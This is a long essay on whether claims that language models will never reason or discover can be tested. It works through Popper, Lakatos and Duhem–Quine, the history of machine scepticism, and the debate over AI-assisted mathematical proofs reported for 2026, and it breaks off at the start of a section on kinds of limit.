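# Can the claim that language models will never do something be tested? Impossibility arguments and the limits of scaling

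## Language models, scaling and the history of claims about what machines cannot do

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Several prominent researchers have argued that these systems can never reason, understand, plan or discover anything, however large they become. Such a claim covers every future model of the same kind, not just the present ones. Whether anyone can test it depends on which models count as the same kind, and therefore on how the models work.

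### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, "all" has a 44% probability of following "so long and thanks for", and "the" has a 33% probability. To write text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model, repeating these steps until it picks a token that marks the end.

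The network turns the run of tokens into probabilities. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position with information from earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. A layer handles all the positions in parallel, which suits modern chips and made training on trillions of tokens practical. But the stack has a fixed number of layers, so the network can take only a fixed number of successive steps to produce each token. Several mathematical proofs about language models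 start from that limit.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts each token of a huge collection of web pages and books from the tokens before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Predicting well takes a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge, which the network picks up without being taught either explicitly. A network that can complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" has learned something about which things are flowers. People disagree about how much a network can learn this way and whether any of it counts as understanding.

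After pretraining, a language model continues text and often does not follow requests. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asked one of OpenAI's early GPT models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore train the model further, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked the better one. In a last stage, they reward the model for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and its parameters shift towards whatever produced them. The model learns from its own attempts in this stage, and a successful attempt need not resemble anything a person has written. Anyone arguing that a language model can only imitate its training text has to account for this stage. It also produces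 a growing share of the gains, according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Training by reward has also taught models to routinely use chain of thought, which began as a prompting technique. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, which become part of its input. Since the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, writing more tokens gives it more steps and a place to keep partial results. Its parameters don't change, so whatever it picks up from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless another program stores it.

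An agent is a language model that can call other programs, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a model is asked what else, besides an Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was made for. The model writes a search command for the remote, and the result names a program called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails, so the model tries "Front Row (software)", reads that the keyboard's function keys also work, and answers with that. As the textbook stresses, the model is still predicting tokens, with commands added to what it can write. This describes the form of the output and leaves open what computation in the network produces it.

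Many current models learn from images and sound as well as text. They split a picture into small patches, or a recording into short slices, and turn each piece into a vector that the network processes alongside the vectors for words. The term "language model" can refer to a bare network trained only on text, to one also trained on pictures and with rewards, or loosely to a whole system in which the network works with tools, stored memory, proof checkers, other copies of itself and human guidance. A claim that language models will never do something may therefore be true of the bare network but false of the whole system.

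Scaling a language model means increasing its parameters, training data and computation. As developers do this, the model's prediction error (roughly, how low a probability it assigned to the tokens that came next) falls along a smooth curve, which they can forecast from smaller models. Each further reduction of the same size requires more scaling than the one before. Because the curve describes an average over a large amount of text, it doesn't show which tasks a model will manage at a given size. The curve alone therefore can't establish that language models will never do a task or that they eventually will.

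The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. They work as agents, write software and have solved major open problems in mathematics. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discusses ten of these problems, whose solutions OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. One was among the most important problems in group theory. Gowers, a mathematician, did not think in August that the models were better than all people at every part of mathematics, and he expected his account to become outdated quickly.

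### From Lovelace to Dreyfus

People doubted what computers could do before any had been built. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. To guard readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) counts the remark as a precursor of today's scepticism and tentatively classes it as a claim about what any computer can compute. That probably overstates her claim, since she was describing one machine and thought that only building and trying it would show, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow mathematical analysis in its whole extent.

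Turing (1950) took up Lovelace's remark in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He thought the evidence she had gave her no reason to credit the Analytical Engine with originality, but that the engine might have been capable of it anyway. The engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned. Some critics had turned her remark into the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he seldom worked out everything that would follow from how he had set them up. He suggested that philosophers and mathematicians overlook this because they tend to assume that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

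Turing also described the general form of these claims under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but says nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Critics usually offered no support, and Turing attributed their confidence to induction from a poor sample. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each useful for only one narrow purpose, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limitations came from a lack of storage, which was changing as he wrote. Until fairly recently, a store of even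 a thousand digits had been very rare.

The diagnosis explains why people believed these claims but does not show that they were wrong, since a careless induction can reach a true conclusion. It also does not apply to critics who argue from how the machine works. Turing took one such argument seriously. Mathematical logic proves that any given digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them, even with unlimited storage. His short reply was that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He also noticed that when someone describes a method by which a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things, critics often object that the method, being mechanical, is "really rather base", and no performance could refute a claim defended in this way.

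Over the next two decades the argument moved to particular methods. Jurafsky and Martin recount how Noam Chomsky's arguments against statistical models of language and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's arguments against neural networks helped turn the field towards explicit symbols and rules, which dominated it from about 1965 to the early 1990s. Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer network cannot compute certain functions. Guerzhoy points out that they can also be read as arguing more broadly that networks with several layers would be impractical for complex functions. Their proof did not cover multilayer networks. Better methods for training such networks became widespread after 1986, and the transformer descends from them.

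The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the dominant approach to artificial intelligence of his day, in which programs applied explicit rules to explicit facts. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) argued that this approach leads to a regress. To make sense of a remark about a knife, a listener has to know whether the setting is domestic, medical or a fight. A computer can recognise the setting only by applying another rule to other features of the scene. Which features matter depends on a wider setting, which requires yet another rule to recognise, and so on. In his account, people avoid the regress because they are always already in a situation that their bodies and needs have organised before any reasoning starts. He concluded that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was "extremely unlikely", and that there were reasons in principle why it could never fully succeed.

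Dreyfus's argument was more specific than his title. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas. Computers could handle the first two, rote association and simple formal tasks such as tic-tac-toe. The third area, which included chess, go and the harder kinds of theorem proving, was also formal, but the possibilities multiplied so fast that programs would need short cuts. He thought people found such short cuts by a kind of perception that nobody could program. The fourth area held everyday activities that are regular without following rules. His leading example was how people resolve the ambiguities of ordinary language, and his table lists "None" under the kind of program that could manage this area.

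Chess became the famous test, and the popular story about it is wrong. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced the tale that Dreyfus had declared no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He had in fact reported, in 1965, that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one early program. (He did lose to a program himself, in 1967.) What he held was that chess was uncomputable in practice, and Martin and Williams reconstruct his case as an argument by elimination:

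- A computer cannot count out every line of play, since there are at least 10^120 possible games.
- There is no formula for the winning move, as there is in the matchstick game nim.
- Rules of thumb for discarding bad moves have exceptions, and experts recognise these without being able to say how.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Besides calculating on an enormous scale, it used a method that was not on the list: it stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave extra weight to moves that had worked well for strong players in the same position. Dreyfus may have been right that experts cannot state what they know as rules, but their games contained a record of that knowledge, and a machine could use it without anyone stating the rules. Martin and Williams see a forerunner of ChatGPT in this. The weak point of the argument was its list of possible methods, which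 was complete only as far as anyone in 1965 could tell.

The area of everyday activities, where Dreyfus placed the translation of natural language, is the more informative one for language models. Jurafsky and Martin report that machine translation now sometimes equals or betters the work of professionals. Anthony Oettinger, who wrote the preface to Dreyfus's book, had allowed that new evidence might one day corroborate or destroy its position. Dreyfus wrote that discrete techniques, which are all a digital computer has, could not directly reproduce adult behaviour in this area. Language models run on digital computers, so translation counts against him if his claim is read broadly, as one about what such machines can achieve. But his argument concerned programs into which people put the facts and rules by hand. He expressly set aside computers that might start like children and learn, though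 he doubted that they would do better. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart distinguished two visions of the computer that had competed since the early 1950s, one as a system for manipulating symbols and the other as a medium for modelling the brain. Language models descend from the second, so their success is no evidence that anyone could have written common sense down as rules.

The best-known critics today also give reasons for their claims, though the reasons differ. The linguist Emily Bender, with Alexander Koller, argues that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, holds that human-level language requires reasoning with symbols, which he thinks present networks cannot do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that intelligence needs a world model, an internal representation of things and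 how they change. Guerzhoy takes the underlying claim to be that a network cannot feasibly learn such a model from text alone.

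## What would refute a claim of "never"

A single language model that does task T would refute the claim that no language model will ever do T, and prove the opposite claim that some model eventually will. Failures can't settle the dispute, however many there are, because a later model may still succeed.

The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959), he proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. Popper noted that laws of nature amount to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines. By this standard, the sceptic about language models makes a scientific claim and the optimist does not, because "one day" rules nothing out. The optimist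 can fix this by adding a date. A prediction that a language model will do T before 2030 is wrong if 2030 arrives without a success.

Physicists reject perpetual motion because a theory that has passed many other tests rules it out, not merely because every inventor has failed so far. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only ruler and compass trisects every angle, so nobody needs to wait for further attempts to settle the question. A claim of "never" about language models could have this kind of support too, but it would have to come from an argument about how the models work, whether about their resources, their architecture or the concepts involved.

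### "Does not" and "cannot"

A critic who says that language models can't do T may mean only that models have failed when people tried to get them to do it. The critic may also mean that today's models can't do T however people prompt them and however many attempts they get, or that no model of this kind could do T, whatever its size and training. A record of failures establishes that models don't do T. It supports the claim that today's models can't do T only if the testers tried hard to make them succeed. It has little bearing on the claim that no such model could ever do T, which is mostly about models that do not exist yet.

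Ordinary reporting blurs these meanings. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was long the most famous open problem in mathematics. Before anyone had a proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, "couldn't pull that off", though it had made progress on a related problem. The headline of Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* also described a failed attempt. Both were right about what had happened, but a reader who took "couldn't" as a claim about what language models can do would have been wrong by 20 November 2026, when a mathematician working with Claude released a proof.

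Forecasters made a similar mistake, but they gave dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus still projected a solution in the 2040s in July, and in 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz allows that some of those forecasts were probably stale. But because they had dates, everyone could see how far off they were, which would have been impossible with "one day" or "not for a long time".

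### Auxiliary assumptions and rescued claims

A counterexample seldom ends a dispute, because scientists never test a claim on its own, a point philosophers call the Duhem–Quine thesis. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that to predict anything from a hypothesis, an experimenter has to add auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole set is false. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further, arguing that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

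Suppose a critic holds that neural networks cannot reason. To get from there to a prediction about mathematics, the critic needs two auxiliary assumptions:

- Finding a proof of a deep theorem takes reasoning.
- When a language model produces such a proof, nothing else (a person or another program) has done the reasoning for it.

The critic can then predict that no language model will produce a proof of a deep theorem. If one does, at least one of the three statements is false, but the proof alone doesn't show which. The critic may give up the original claim, or may decide that the theorem could be proved by brute-force search, or that a mathematician did the hard part.

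Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be good science. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit was also slightly off. Nobody found it, and explaining Mercury's orbit turned out to require replacing Newton's theory.

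Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked with Popper, drew a test from such histories in 1970. He called a series of revisions progressive if each one predicts something new and some of these predictions come true. A series is degenerating if each revision only accommodates the latest contrary evidence. By this test the Neptune hypothesis was progressive because it predicted where astronomers would find a new planet. A defender of "never" who answers a counterexample with "but the model had help" has to make a new prediction too, for instance that models without help will keep failing at problems of the same difficulty. Without such a prediction, the revision protects the claim only by removing its testable content.

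In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes degenerating revision as a "shell game", in which people respond to each AI achievement by saying that nobody had ever denied it was possible, and then name something AI has not yet done as the test that really counts. Turing described much the same habit in 1950. But Aaronson names no one, and the criticism is fair only if the same person changed the test. If one critic treats chess as the decisive test and another chooses theorem proving, the second has not changed position when the first turns out to be wrong. Applying Lakatos's test fairly means following a single author's statements over time and checking which ones came before the result.

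### Four things to fix in advance

We can tell whether an observation contradicts a claim of "never" only if the claim's author has specified the system, the task, the threshold for success and the resources allowed. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show how much the answer depends on each of these.

The system may be a bare network or something much larger. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of the run. The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution. It took another 17 hours to translate the solution into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Different groups of agents tried different versions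 of the problem, the organisers fed an intermediate result about the related Euler equations back into the search, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex consolidated insights between groups. The run refutes the claim that no system made of language models will solve a Millennium problem, but it doesn't show whether one copy of the model could have done it alone.

The same result illustrates why the task needs an exact description. The solution shows that a fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, if a smooth external force acts on it. Aaronson noted in September that the case without an external force remained open. A critic who had said that AI would never "solve Navier–Stokes" could have pointed to that case and claimed still to be right. Words such as "reason" and "discover" are much vaguer, and don't describe a task until someone says which performances would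 count.

A claim of "never" may mean "never once", which a single success would refute. It may also mean "never reliably", and refuting that takes a known number of attempts on a known list of problems, with the failures included.

Anyone who claims that language models cannot solve hard problems should specify a computing budget, because the claim may be true for an hour of computation and false for a year of it. Aaronson puts the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes run at about $15 million or more. A month later, OpenAI released a batch of results that cost between $100 and $1,000 each, according to a rough estimate in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

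Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, set a test that fixed most of this beforehand. *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on his blog, traces the test to an earlier post there, whose half-joking title was that AI only counts when it gets to his own field. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest article for Anthropic, explains the choice of problem. Some well-informed people had told him that language models were close to a ceiling and would do no impressive work in physics, while others, equally well informed, expected superintelligence within a few years. He wanted a task in his old subfield that he knew from experience to be hard, and he wanted the difficulty to lie in the amount of calculation, because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. About a month after he issued the challenge, Claude calculated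 a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory of particle physics. Because he had published the challenge first, nobody could change the standard once the answer was known.

### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence without forgetting any grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applied the distinction to tests that compare people with neural networks. Firestone argued that a machine, like a person, may fail for reasons incidental to the ability being tested, and that a fair comparison has to give both equivalent tasks and constraints.

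One of Firestone's examples is a set of images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a network confidently labels as, say, an armadillo. Part of this apparent difference in ability, which seemed to show that people and networks see in entirely different ways, came from a difference in the task. Only the networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people labels to choose from and asked which one the machine had picked, people did much better than chance.

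Prompting creates the same problem for tests of language models. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that one of OpenAI's models solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic word problems, and 78.7% when the researchers added the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The added words didn't change the model's parameters and only prompted it to write out its reasoning. A tester who had run only the first trial might have wrongly concluded from the model's failures that it was unable to solve most of the problems.

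Defenders of language models can abuse this point as easily as critics can abuse auxiliary assumptions. If they blame every failure on the prompt, no test can refute the claim that "the model can do T". Testers can prevent this by counting prompting effort as a resource and setting a limit on it before the test, such as a number of attempts or a week of an expert's time. If the model still fails, it cannot currently do T within that limit.

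Success can also mislead, because the question and its solution may have been in the training text, or the question may contain an accidental clue. So a critic whose claim is about competence can accept that a model answered correctly and still deny that it has the ability. This is reasonable if the critic names the shortcut and proposes a test that would expose it, such as a version of the problem with no published answer. The claim that a machine could do everything a person does and still not understand is different, because no performance could be evidence for or against it.

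### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a hard case because almost everyone agrees about what happened but people still disagree about what it refutes. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the hypothesis for newcomers as the claim that the number of primes up to *n* differs from a simple estimate by not much more than the square root of *n*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written paper. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a family of related functions. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who pointed out that people had been naming this problem for three decades as a sign of dangerously advanced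 AI. That makes it harder to suspect, as one could with most other problems, that the machine had just happened to find one that suited it.

Mathematicians had also agreed beforehand on how to check such a proof. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask of any Lean proof by an AI eight days earlier:

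- Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

The communities that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day. Two tools confirmed that it proves the library's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Aaronson noted on the day of the announcement that Lean has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, but that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting.

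In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function vanishes at a point, which one finds by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge had in mind a simplified setting where two different ideas came together, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then went much further. To imitate multiplicity, it proposed a chain of theta lifts, which convert between different kinds of highly symmetric functions. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links. Alpöge says this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that there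 were tens of comparable moments. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that builds on Stepanov's ideas, to 16 November.

Two days after the announcement, Gary Marcus replied in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it, and gave four reasons. To judge these reasons by Lakatos's test, we can compare them with his shorter post of 7 October about OpenAI's results, *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), written six weeks before the proof.

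Marcus's first reason is human guidance. He says that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI, steered the process for months, and that as far as he can tell "current AI could *not* have done it on its own". Alpöge's own account supports the part about steering. The proof is not evidence for or against the second part, because nobody has reported running the same model with the same computation but without a mathematician. Marcus has moved from saying that AI did not do it alone to saying that it currently could not, though he signals that this is a judgment. He did not include human guidance among the doubts in his October post, so he raised this point after the result. It would still be a legitimate revision if he used it to predict that models without expert guidance will not solve problems of this rank.

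The second reason is Lean, which Marcus describes as a special-purpose symbolic system. He has long argued that neural networks need to work together with symbolic reasoning, and *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, defends this at length against the view that scaling is enough. Lean is symbolic, so a network that works with it is the kind of hybrid he has recommended. In October he had already raised the possibility that OpenAI's results came from "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". He also says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. By Lakatos's standard, this prediction is the best of his four points, because he made it before the proof and it would be wrong if language models made equally rapid progress in a field where no program can check the answers.

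But this point is weaker than it seems, because Lean can identify invalid steps and fill in some routine ones, but it does not suggest chains of theta lifts. There are so many possible proofs that a checker paired with a poor source of ideas would reject candidates for ever, so whatever proposed the steps must have been good at it. Alpöge proposed some of them and, on his account, Claude increasingly did too. He writes that he and Claude have "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that at least some of the mathematics came before the Lean code. Marcus rightly asked in October whether OpenAI's model had produced its proofs in one go and used Lean only afterwards, or had gone back and forth between the two. If the model used Lean only afterwards, Lean explains why people can trust the proofs but not how the model found them.

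Third, the work relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built by hundreds and perhaps thousands of people. Marcus infers that the method will not carry over to biology, business or robotics, which have no such library. This extends his point about verifiable domains in the October post, which does not mention mathlib. The lack of a comparable library is a reason to expect slower progress in those fields, but not to think progress impossible, since people can build libraries. Relying on earlier work also does not set Claude apart from mathematicians, who start from what others have proved.

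The last reason is narrow generality. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. In October he had written that OpenAI's new system might be a real step towards general intelligence or might have "no generality whatsoever". That sentence allows for every outcome, as does his conclusion in November that the generality of the method is "not at all obvious". To make his claim testable, he would have to name a field and a date. The analogy is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose language model that people also use to write software and, in von Hippel's case, to do physics.

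Two supporting details in the November post have not held up well. Marcus calls the proof inelegant because it is 250,000 pages long, a figure he took from Alpöge's announcement. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the number a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Marcus also writes that, as far as he has heard, the proof introduces no new techniques, but Alpöge's statement describes new ideas from Fourier analysis and the long chain of lifts. Neither detail matters much to the argument, since a proof can be valid even if it is inelegant and uses only known techniques.

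The case refutes the claim that no system containing a language model would ever prove the Riemann hypothesis. It does not refute Marcus's view that networks need symbolic tools, because this network had one. But it still challenges that view, because anyone who says that a network cannot reason has to explain what Claude was doing when it outpaced a leading number theorist. Lean's role in catching its mistakes does not explain that.

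### Results without a guide

Other evidence, some of it older than Marcus's reply, bears on whether language models need expert guidance for serious mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues note that this rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents like the one in September. By their count, 90 of the solved problems are among the 500 most important in mathematics, as ranked by AI models, and at least three results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the discipline's best-known prize.

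These results are strong evidence against a general need for guidance, with some reservations about the best of them. One of the three is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which places the zeros of the zeta function on a single line. The result is that no zero has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI said that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suppose that it took far more than three hours. OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so readers cannot tell whether the other prompts only stated the problem or included a good hint.

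The release also shows that the result depends on the threshold for success. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. By the company's count, 63% of the 372 are full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, so anyone making a claim about reliability also has to specify which problems it covers. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within days, and another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

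On 2 December Anthropic released a result with even less human involvement. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with infinitely many dimensions in which lengths and angles are defined) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) records that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean code from scratch and ran it through three independent checkers. They also checked that it concerned Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians had found such operators on the wider class of Banach spaces in the 1980s. As a control, they deleted "closed" from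 the conditions, and the proof failed, as it should.

Marcus had written only about the Riemann hypothesis, so neither release contradicts what he said about guidance there. But they leave little support for the general lesson a reader might draw from it. They do not affect his point about verification, since both involve mathematics and used Lean.

Different versions of "never" therefore fare differently on the same few months of evidence:

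| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No system that includes a language model will prove the Riemann hypothesis | False since 20 November |
| No language model will prove the Riemann hypothesis without expert guidance | Not refuted: Alpöge guided Claude |
| No language model will solve a well-known open problem from a single prompt | False since 6 October |
| No language model will solve most of a broad list of open problems at about three hours of computation each | Not refuted: progress on 372 of about 4,000 |

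### Mossel's charge against the other side

Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, has turned Popper's criterion on the optimists. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argued in January that reports of language models reasoning or discovering new science are not scientific claims, because nobody can refute them. He gives four grounds:

- Nobody outside the companies can search the training data, so a supposed discovery may have been in it, perhaps in another language or formulation.
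- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat a result.
- Reports usually leave out the transcript, so readers can't tell whether the model or the scientist had the idea.
- Failed attempts go unpublished, and nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI.

He proposes that the training algorithm, the data with a tool for searching it, the model and the full transcript should be public. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton takes a related position, asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

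Most of the claims that Mossel criticises are, strictly speaking, falsifiable. "This model found this proof, and the proof is new" would be false if someone found an earlier copy of the proof, or a transcript in which the mathematician supplies the key idea. Mossel has shown that the companies hold much of the evidence that could refute such a claim. That is a serious fault in the reporting, not in the logic of the claim, and publishing the evidence would fix it.

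His objection bears on the sceptics too. Popper held that only an effect others can reproduce refutes a theory. If no outsider can check whether a language model has ever reasoned its way to a discovery, then no report of such a discovery can refute "language models never reason", and the sceptic's claim is as unfalsifiable as the optimist's. Mathematical proofs are a partial exception, because anyone with a computer can recheck a Lean proof, whatever has happened to the model since. But they cannot repeat the process by which the model and the people found it.

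On novelty, the autumn's results are strong evidence against Mossel's suspicion. If the training data contained a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, no number theorist had noticed it. (Alessandro Masullo had written an unpublished 940-page draft, but Torres reports that readers found problems in it within hours of its release.) For the invariant subspace problem, two 2023 preprints had wrongly claimed that every operator of the relevant kind has an invariant subspace, so a model that only repeated what it had read could easily have given the wrong answer. None of this shows that the ingredients were new. Alpöge's proof builds on Stepanov, and proofs by people also combine older ideas. Mossel's worry is strongest for the Navier–Stokes result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, publicly questioned whether their private sessions with Codex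 had informed OpenAI's work. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't search the data to check.

The objection about changing models is now somewhat weaker. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, which settled a conjecture from 1979. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports, and Lean had verified both. This suggests that the ability is not limited to one version of one model that will no longer be available, although it is not strictly a replication, since neither company reran the other's experiment.

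OpenAI's October release partly answers the objection about failed attempts, because it gave the number of problems the model had tried. Marcus overlooked this when he wrote the next day that "We know nothing about the failure rate", though his complaints about the undisclosed architecture and training were justified. Failures don't matter for a claim of "never once", because one correct proof refutes it, however many attempts failed before it. They do matter for claims about reliability and for claims that AI makes scientists more productive. The productivity claims also need the comparison with unaided work that Mossel asks for.

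The biggest gap in the evidence is still the lack of transcripts. Readers have the prompts for ten of OpenAI's results, but for the Riemann hypothesis they have only Alpöge's recollections and a timeline. Marcus's judgment that Claude could not have managed alone and the opposite judgment, that Alpöge hardly mattered by the end, both rest on those few pages. A full record of the sessions would show who proposed the decisive steps. To find out whether Alpöge's guidance was necessary, Anthropic would also have to give the same model the problem without guidance or the finished proof, allow it a comparable amount of computation, and publish the result even if it failed.

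## The kinds of limit and what each would have to show

A claim that language models will never do something can rest on several kinds of argument, and evidence that refutes one kind may not refute another. Multiplying long numbers is a useful task for comparing these arguments because every problem has one right answer that anyone can check with a calculator. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) made a "never" claim about this task, writing that language models "still don't truly understand multiplication" however much data people train them on.

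Marcus was discussing MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit problems right, against about 5% for ChatGPT, but did worse as the numbers grew longer. Marcus inferred that it was generalising from similar examples and had never learned the algorithm. He thought that a hybrid system might well work, but that language models on their own "remain stuck".

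The algorithm he had in mind is simple. It multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other and adds up the results column by column. For 12 × 34, the units column holds 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column holds 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column holds 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, so the answer is 408. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² one-digit products, which is 16 for four-digit numbers and 81 for nine-digit ones. A language model that writes out its working can do these one after another. If it has to answer at once, it gets only one pass through its layers for each token of the answer.

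### Six kinds of limit

Guerzhoy uses concepts from the theory of computation to sort sceptical arguments into five kinds. He defines them for "human-level language generation", which he admits is hard to specify, but they can be applied to any task.

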